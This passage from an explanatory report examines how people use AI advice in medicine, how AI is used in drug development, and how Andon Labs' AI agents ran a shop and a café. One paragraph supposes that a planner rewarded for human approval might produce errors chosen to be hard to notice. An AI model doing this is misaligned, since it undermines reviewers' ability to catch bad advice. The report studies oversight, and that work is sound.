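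The firm could have the system choose the best suggestion for its circumstances, but that would hand over the judgement that was supposed to keep people in control. Owners with poor judgement have the most performance to gain, but they are also the least able to tell when the system has chosen something they wouldn't want.

### Members of the public with a medical question

Medical researchers have compared people using a model with the model on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web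 searches and their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the correct next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

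The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked information the model needed, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, people often failed to use the suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were right, so users still had to choose among them.

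Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice greatly. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also had another AI model play the patient, which is a cheaper way to look for such problems. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A firm that tests its designs and instructions on simulated assemblers may likewise overestimate how well real assemblers will do and misjudge which steps they will find hard.

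### Doctors and clinical officers

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should omit fewer important details when they question a model, but they may still not use a good answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

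Medical students gained far more from a model in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Those who used one gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. In one case, 85% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and nobody in the control group did. Perhaps the students accepted the model's answer because they had no strong opinion of their own. If so, bad advice would be dangerous because they would accept that too.

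Neither of those trials involved patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI adviser called AI Consult in everyday care. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice, see most of Penda's patients. AI Consult reads the medical record as the officer writes it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing, but may ignore its advice.

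Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the tool. The tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of this fall may reflect better records rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked at Penda and at OpenAI, which supplied the model.

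Getting clinicians to use the advice took a lot of work. In an earlier version of the tool, they had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Even then, they often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the tool run automatically. In tests, it first gave its advice when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda moved the advice earlier. It also had to cut the number of red warnings, because clinicians who see too many begin to ignore them all.

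The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Clinicians also seem to have learned from it, since the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

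After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Chance could still explain the adjusted result, which is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

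The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Most patients get better anyway, and some don't for reasons outside the clinic's control. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Experts again judged that clinicians with AI produced better diagnoses and treatment plans. The patients' results neither confirm nor contradict the clear success that those documents alone would suggest. The one measurable gain was a small drop in spending on antibiotics, about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents.

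### Whether people catch bad advice

An approval step protects a firm only if people reject bad documents and accept good ones. Clinicians at Penda rejected a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs with red warnings and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was not justified in 72% of cases.

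Radiologists have shown the opposite weakness, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The experimenters made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

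Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group missed more than half of the planted errors. Radiologists who use a real system for months might learn when to doubt it. But if it were wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, they might doubt it even less.

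Wrong advice can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A reviewer who reads the AI's conclusion first is therefore not checking the document independently. The lamp firm could have its engineer judge a drawing before seeing the system's assessment of it.

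People sometimes agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by showing doctors the AI assistant's suggestions in only some cases, though it made them in every case. Thirteen doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The advice may have caused this 17-point difference, but it could also be due to chance.

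In the same study, doctors listed a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favoured the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. The company that makes the assistant also helped write the study. Still, AI advice can improve people's decisions overall while making them worse at catching its errors.

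Suppose an engineer working alone judges 80% of the lamp firm's drawings correctly. With correct AI advice the engineer is right 95% of the time, and with wrong advice 40%. If the advice is right nine times in ten, the engineer's overall accuracy rises to 89.5%. Overall accuracy improves as long as the advice is wrong less than about 27% of the time. But on the drawings where the AI is wrong, the engineer judges half as many correctly as when working alone. The owners would see better overall results and might conclude that their safeguard was working.

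*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without it. People tend to defer more to advice that is harder to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Both problems apply to launch plans and price lists, which are hard to check and easy to explain persuasively.

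*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments with the notes of doctors who hadn't. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably didn't copy the assessments wholesale. But the assessments also had no detectable effect on diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, so it is unclear whether the doctors were exercising judgement or paying little attention.

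In all these studies, the wrong advice was either an unintentional model error or an error planted by the experimenters, and nobody chose the errors for being hard to notice. A planner that steers towards an outcome, or one that was rewarded in training when people approved its advice, might produce errors that are harder to notice. People might spot an order to do something plainly cruel more easily than a wrong rating on a scan, but they may not recognise the cruelty if they see only a small part of the plan.

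### The question, the answer and the action

The trials differ in where the benefit of AI got lost. In some of them, the figures allow a rough comparison.

| Trial | Before the answer | In the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public with medical questions (Bean and colleagues) | About 26 percentage points | About 5 points, even with the full scenario | At least 34 points |
| Assembling DNA (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Not separable from the answer | 31 of 60 people had no workable plan | 17 of the other 29 failed |
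| Red warnings at Penda (Agweyu and colleagues) | Depends on what the clinician has entered | 4% unsafe or inappropriate | 80% not followed in full |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | No difference found between strong and weak | No difference found | Accounts for the gap between strong and weak |

The columns overlap somewhat because a vague question can cause a wrong answer, which is why the DNA task has no separate figure for the question. Some warnings were wrong, so not following one in full wasn't always a loss. But in every row, a good deal went wrong after the AI gave its advice, and better advice alone would not have fixed that.

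A firm can reduce the loss before the answer by giving the system the records directly, as Penda did, or by having it ask for missing details. More capable models should reduce the loss in the answer. The loss after the answer is harder to reduce, because most ways of getting people to follow good advice also make them more likely to follow bad advice. If the lamp firm praises its staff for doing what the system recommends, they will act on more of its bad ideas as well as more of its good ones.

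The firm needs its staff to accept good documents much more often than bad ones. It could measure the difference much as Dratsch and colleagues did, by adding a few drawings with known faults to the pile that its engineer reviews and removing them before they reach the factory. If the engineer approves 95% of the sound drawings and 60% of the faulty ones, the approval step has some value, but the owners shouldn't rely on it for anything dangerous.

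Careful checking also takes time. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Peter Hall reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey may include too many frequent AI users because the researchers recruited through online panels. The pattern still matches what Amdahl's law predicts when planning gets faster but lab work doesn't.

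All the figures from the laboratory and clinical studies come from older models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so such trials will probably keep lagging behind new models. Even the Spanish simulation, published in September 2026, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models would probably give fewer wrong answers in all these settings. It is less clear that people would use them better, since the model in the 2024 trial already scored higher alone than physicians did with its help.

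## Drug development from molecule to approval: case reports

In many of the trials just described, people failed to make good use of advice. Drug companies should have less of this problem, because they already work through documents. Trained staff carry out written protocols, inspectors check whether they did, and the law forbids a company from giving a new drug to people until a regulator has had a chance to read the plan. This makes drug development the most favourable case for an artifact chain. If chains fail here, they will probably fail for lamps too, but success here is weaker evidence that they would work in fields that haven't spent decades developing such documents.

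### From a target to a decision

A drug usually starts with a *target*, a molecule in the body (often a protein) whose activity the drug is meant to change. The table shows the American route from target to a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The lengths of the three phases are FDA figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The time for finding a molecule is the conventional range quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI.

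| Link | Artifact | Who carries it out | Usual time | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Report on why a protein matters in the disease | Biologists, using cells and tissue | 2.5 to 4 years, including the molecule | Whether changing its activity affects the disease process |
| Molecule | Structures, and recipes for making them | Chemists | Included above | Strength, stability, effects on other proteins |
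| Animal studies | Study protocols | Toxicology laboratories | About a year | Harmful doses, damaged organs |
| Application to begin human trials | Results so far, manufacturing details, first trial protocol | FDA reviewers | 30 days | Permission, questions or a stop |
| Phase 1 | Trial protocol | Clinic staff, with 20 to 100 people | Several months | Side effects, a tolerable dose |
| Phase 2 | Trial protocol | Doctors, with up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First signs of benefit |
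| Phase 3 | Trial protocol | Doctors at many hospitals, with 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Benefit compared with an alternative, less common side effects |
| Marketing application | All the results, factory records, proposed label | FDA reviewers and inspectors | 8 months to a year | Questions, inspection findings |
| Answers to the questions | New analyses, sometimes new trials | Company staff, then reviewers again | Days to years | Approval, or a refusal with reasons |

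A company normally writes each protocol after seeing the results of the previous study, so the series of studies adapts to results even if each protocol is fixed. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that remain get through phase 3, so about 6% get through all three. (Industry surveys usually put the phase 3 rate above half, which would roughly double the total.) A reviewer can tell before a trial starts whether its protocol protects the patients and includes enough of them, but not whether the drug will work.

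### An AI-designed drug in phase 3

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to rank possible targets from gene and protein data, scientific papers and patents. TNIK, a protein few people had studied in connection with this disease, ranked first on one of its lists. A second program generated molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested the promising ones, and the results informed the next designs.

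Insilico Medicine reports that its programmes take 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate drug, and that chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules in each. The company itself decides when a molecule is good enough to count as a candidate. Of its 31 candidates, 13 have received permission for human trials. *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by its researchers, says this speed matters only if the drugs prove safe and effective in people.

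The first real evidence on that came from a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. According to Insilico Medicine, doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug passed. The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

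Each group had only about 18 patients, and the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said that larger trials would have to confirm the result. The measurements were also noisy. Two patients' readings differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment, and in a group of 18, one such patient can shift the average by over 30 millilitres. In early results from November 2024, AJMC (2024) gave the fall on placebo as 62.3 millilitres, which made the drug's apparent advantage about 161 millilitres. In a later report on the same patients, the advantage was about 119 millilitres.

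The phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treating each patient for a year. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. McTiernan (2026) points out in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that the design mirrors the trial behind the FDA's October 2025 approval of nerandomilast, another drug for the disease. Much of the plan therefore came from a precedent that regulators had already accepted. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

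People made the large decisions between these links. Managers chose which candidate to pay for, regulators decided whether each trial could start, and hospital professors lead the trials. But Insilico also has an AI program that predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, and says it uses the program to improve trials. If managers choose the trial design with the best forecast, the software does some of the steering toward outcomes, as in the mixture that Ought described for business advice. The forecast can't do much harm unnoticed here, because the trial will show whether it was right and the company's staff don't decide on approval.

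### A few rounds in the laboratory

Several AI systems have gone through the first links much faster by looking for new uses of existing drugs. The one that made most of the decisions itself is Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. It settled on a cleaning process in which cells at the back of the eye swallow worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. It then suggested and ranked 30 drugs that might help the cells swallow more of this material.

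Scientists tested the top five by giving cells in a dish beads that glow once swallowed. One drug, Y-27632, worked. After analysing these results, Robin proposed both a second experiment to see which genes the drug had switched on and a new set of drugs, of which the scientists tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin received the results of all three experiments.

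People still made choices that affected the results. Robin had specified fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the scientists used beads because they had them. They took the doses from published papers, picking the highest where papers disagreed. Robin wrote outlines, not step-by-step protocols, so people who knew how to run the test supplied details such as letting the cells mature for a week. Someone without that experience, like the beginners in the Active Site trial, might not have got a result from the same outline.

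Data analysis is the least reliable step in this process. Robin's data-analysis program found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results favoured the drug, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to spend millions on it, and the company could notice it only because a person had repeated the analysis. An AI system that proposes a drug should therefore not be the only judge of how well the drug did, even if nobody suspects the system of cheating.

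Robin's ranking method is closer to process-based training than to a search for good outcomes. To build the judge that compared drugs, the researchers asked experts which of two proposals they preferred and turned their answers into instructions for a language model. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten matched the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair twice, the judge gave the same answer 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. The researchers also noticed that Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, so they had it follow a fixed script instead of choosing, although the drug candidates still changed with the data.

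*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole project took two and a half months, including building the system. A version published in *Nature* in May 2026 added tests in cells taken from human eyes and a second drug, KL001, which nobody has given to a person. None of this shows that ripasudil helps anyone see. The researchers didn't ask eye specialists to pick their own five drugs for comparison, so it's hard to say how much Robin's choices contributed.

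Scientists kept more control when they used Google's AI co-scientist, because they set the research objective themselves. In this system, several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that it helped find existing drugs and drug combinations that worked against acute myeloid leukaemia in laboratory tests. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, scientists tested three types of drugs that the system had recommended, and two of them reduced scarring in the laboratory. The liver study was essentially one round, from a question to a list to a test. The system also guided the steps of the test, but the scientists insisted on reviewing its hypotheses and saw it as an aid to their own reasoning.

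Other systems have designed proteins from scratch or modified known ones. In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues described in 2025, a language model playing the lead scientist held meetings with other models playing specialists and a critic. A human researcher set the agenda and commented occasionally. The models chose to modify four known nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to newer variants of the Covid-19 virus, and chose the software to do it. The software altered the nanobodies over repeated rounds, then people made and tested 92 designs. Two bound better to a recent variant and still bound to the original virus. The models made most of the scientific choices, but they made them before any laboratory results came back.

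In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually takes specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose which designs to test in the laboratory. Proteins based on designs from one of the GPT-6 models, GPT-6.2, showed signs of binding to all five targets. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound.

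An 11% success rate is good enough at this step. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The planner can be wrong most of the time because tests are cheap and a failed protein harms nobody. A company can't run phase 3 trials on 20 drugs and keep the one that works. Binding is also only an early requirement for a drug, which must then reach the right tissue and last long enough there without affecting the rest of the body.

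### The first approval

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for a rival pill, deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

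It is doubtful that zasocitinib should be called the first approved AI drug, though headlines will probably call it that if the FDA approves it. Nimbus Therapeutics, the company that discovered it, combined physics-based simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the target was already well known. Nimbus's head of research has said he wouldn't use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. Approval would show that software can help with an early step while people do the rest, which few people doubted. It would be little evidence of how well today's AI systems could plan a whole programme.

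Deucravacitinib also shows that whether a drug program has succeeded depends on the outcome chosen as its goal. The drug won approval in 2022, and its maker, Bristol Myers Squibb, expected it to become a blockbuster, which usually means sales of over $1 billion a year. Pharmaphorum reports that sales in 2025 were $291 million, so the program had achieved approval but was still well short of its sales goal.

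### Changing course during a trial

A company that finds a problem during a trial can write an *amendment*, a new version of the protocol. For example, the entry rules may be too strict for the company to find enough patients, or a dose may cause nausea. Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development have tracked amendments for years and find that most trials need at least one.

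An AI system could draft an amendment within minutes, but regulators and ethics committees have to approve important changes and staff at every hospital have to learn the new version, which takes longer. Suppose a trial has 47 centres, as rentosertib's does, and each needs approval from its own committee. If each committee has a 90% chance of answering within eight weeks, independently of the others, the chance that all 47 do so is 0.9⁴⁷, or under 1%. Some patients will almost certainly be on the old version while others are on the new one, which complicates the analysis. A planner would save more time by avoiding the need for an amendment, for instance by checking the entry rules against hospital records before the trial starts.

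In an *adaptive trial*, the company writes the rules for changing course into the first protocol. It might plan to test two doses and a placebo on 100 patients each, and to drop the weaker dose once each group has 50. The trial then needs 250 patients rather than 300. Because the regulator approved the rule at the start, the company gets some of the benefit of feedback without having to write a new document or ask permission at the halfway point.

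The rules have to be set beforehand because repeated testing raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. If a drug does nothing, a trial that tests for a difference once at the usual 5% level will wrongly find one 5% of the time. Testing five times as the data come in, and stopping as soon as a difference appears, raises that to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks, so that the total risk stays at 5%. They can do this only if they know in advance when people will look at the data and what they will do with the results.

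Trials also control who can see the results. In a blinded trial, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug. A separate committee looks at the results by group while the trial is running, but the company's planners normally don't. An AI planner working for the company couldn't adjust the trial towards a favourable result either, because it wouldn't know which way the results were going. Few other industries deliberately withhold feedback from a planner, and the lamp firm would find it expensive to do so.

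An adaptive protocol can state what to do if a dose fails, but not what to do about a side effect nobody thought of. The regulator's questions are even harder to foresee, because they depend on results that don't exist when the company writes its plan. Inspectors may also find a fault in a factory, another company's drug of the same type may turn out to damage the heart, or a rival's approval may change what counts as a good treatment. Companies reduce the risk of unexpected questions by meeting the FDA before phase 3 to ask what evidence it will want, which requires more documents from both sides.

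Even experienced companies fail to give the FDA satisfactory answers. When the FDA won't approve an application in its current form, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the reasons. Ophthalmology Times reports that Aldeyra received its third such letter for reproxalap, a treatment for dry eye disease, in March 2026. Another company received one for ONS-5010, a treatment for a different form of macular degeneration from the one Robin worked on. A better writer can help if the application is missing an analysis, but if the trials didn't show enough benefit, the company needs another trial.

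### How much time a fast planner would save

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered what would hold back a very capable AI in biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI systems that do everything a biologist does, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run, and listed five limits on what extra intelligence could achieve:

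- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and patients take time to respond.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need for consent restrict what people will allow.
- Physical laws can't be broken at all.

Amodei still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thought intelligence would eventually find ways around several of the limits, for example by inventing better measurements, and that it would be wrong to treat today's delays as permanent.

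The delays in the table allow a rough estimate of how much time faster writing and discovery could save. Suppose a successful drug takes 39 months to find, 15 months for animal studies and permission to test it in people, 6, 18 and 30 months for the three trial phases, and 12 months for the FDA's review. That adds up to ten years. Suppose writing protocols, reports and applications adds another year. An AI system that did all the writing instantly and found the molecule in 15 months, as Insilico's did, would cut the total from 11 years to eight. Even if the system also found the molecule instantly, the remaining steps would take nearly seven years, so by Amdahl's law the whole process would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

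The dates for rentosertib suggest that the gaps between trials deserve more attention than they get in the table. According to *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, enrolment in the phase 2a trial began in April 2023 and the last follow-up was in August 2024. That is 16 months for a 12-week treatment, so finding patients took most of the time. Another 25 months passed before the first patient in phase 3 took a dose, and results should come 37 months after that. If an AI system could have removed the whole 25-month gap, the time from first enrolment to phase 3 results would fall from 78 months to 53. But some of the gap must have gone on raising money, talking to regulators and making the drug, which are only partly paperwork.

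More effective drugs would save more time than writing documents faster. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Treating the last patient takes 12 of the 37 months in rentosertib's phase 3, which leaves about 25 for finding patients and analysing the data. If nearly all of that time goes on finding 320 patients, a trial that needed only 80 could finish about a year and a half sooner. Regulators might still want more patients to check safety, because a trial that gives a drug to 80 people has about a three-in-four chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 300.

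A planner could also reduce the number of failures. If better targets raised the share of drugs that pass phase 2 from 33% to 66%, companies would get twice as many approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, provided the later pass rates stayed the same. No drug would arrive sooner, but more drugs would reach patients. It is still unknown whether AI can do this. Insilico's faster searches don't show that it can, because a search can be faster without finding better targets.

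### Robots at the bench

Some companies are already automating early steps of drug development. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model proposed batches of recipes for making proteins without living cells, robots mixed them and measured the results, and the model used those results to propose the next batch. People mainly prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and supervised. Insilico Medicine has also used an automated laboratory to study how blocking TNIK affects ageing cells.

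This makes each round much faster and removes the differences in technique that spoiled so many handoffs between laboratories. The robots also need exact instructions, so a model can't leave gaps for a skilled technician to fill, as Robin did. But a technician reads a protocol before carrying it out and may object. When robots run thousands of recipes, nobody will read them all, so supervisors have to set limits instead, such as a list of permitted ingredients, a maximum volume and a budget. Such limits work well for mixing harmless proteins in tiny amounts, but would work less well in a laboratory that handles viruses, where a dangerous recipe may use the same ingredients as a safe one.

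## Shops and product businesses directed by AI and staffed by people

In drug development, a regulator reads each plan before anyone acts on it. In 2026 Andon Labs, a small San Francisco company, took almost the opposite approach in a shop and a café. It gave an AI agent an outcome to achieve, along with money, a phone and email, and let it direct the staff from hour to hour. Andon Labs studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, and it expected to find faults.

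### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna got $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also hired the clerks, some after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras. Andon Labs is the clerks' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

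In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right. Particle's *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* gives early figures of about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales. By late April the shop had lost $13,000, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). In September a reporter from the news site SFGATE, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

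The latest figure is harder to interpret. A photograph from early December in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a screen on the shop's counter with the amount $26,247.21 and no label. If that amount is total sales since April, the shop takes in about $110 a day. Luna pays the clerks $22 or $24 an hour, so one clerk costs at least $176 for an eight-hour day. If the amount is the money left, the shop has been losing money faster since September than before.

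Some of this loss has little to do with how Luna directs people. SFGATE's reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and compared the stock of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers to joke Christmas presents. A human buyer could have chosen the same poor stock, as could Luna if it had only been writing a single document.

### The dismissal in August

Six days before hiring the clerks, Luna wrote a staff handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. Luna then lost track of the handbook. One clerk arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. At that rate, the rule would have required a formal warning after about four shifts. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals. Over several months it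 gave the clerk warnings and arranged extra training, but it never applied its own rule. The clerk had also bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

In August someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and then judge whether the clerk was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. The Andon employee told it that the clerk had already received warnings, and after more prompting Luna agreed to dismiss the clerk. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. A person broke the news to the clerk in a conversation, as Luna had advised, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026).

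Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. The company admitted in the same post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that it had needed to remind Luna to act. It seems generous to call the firing Luna's decision, since people raised the problem, pointed Luna to the rule, supplied the most important fact and told the clerk. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the clerk much sooner.

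The human review was also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer, Andon Labs, had already pushed Luna towards the decision. To find out what Luna would have decided on its own, Andon Labs could have given it the handbook and the full attendance record and asked only once.

Luna planned well here but executed badly. The handbook was clear enough that a human manager with a list of arrival times could have used it to apply the rule in a minute.

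### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April with an AI agent, Mona, as manager. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two baristas. One of them told Nova News (*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*) that he first thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. He got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona.

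The café sold more than the shop did at first. It took in 44,000 kronor in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But in May, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the café had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, after sales of just over $5,700. Part of the budget presumably went on one-time equipment purchases.

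Mona's orders were often strange. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by Andon Labs, which says that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept going bad, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

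Other mistakes wasted outsiders' time. Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*.

### Where things went wrong

The table sorts the best-documented failures by their main source. Most of the San Francisco cases come from The Next Web. The electrical cover comes from an *IEEE Spectrum* interview that Slashdot quotes, and the repeat orders come from Newser's *At This Cafe, the Staff Is Human but the Boss Is AI* (2026).

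| What happened | Main source | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale | Planning | A person reading the order first |
| Luna picked a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront | Planning, and perhaps a confusing web menu | The same |
| Customers couldn't buy two mugs while Luna was offline, because no clerk had permission to take payment | Planning | A written rule for when Luna is unavailable |
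| Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every clerk asking someone to come in | Memory | A copy on the wall |
| Mona ordered the same goods repeatedly | Memory | A stock list |
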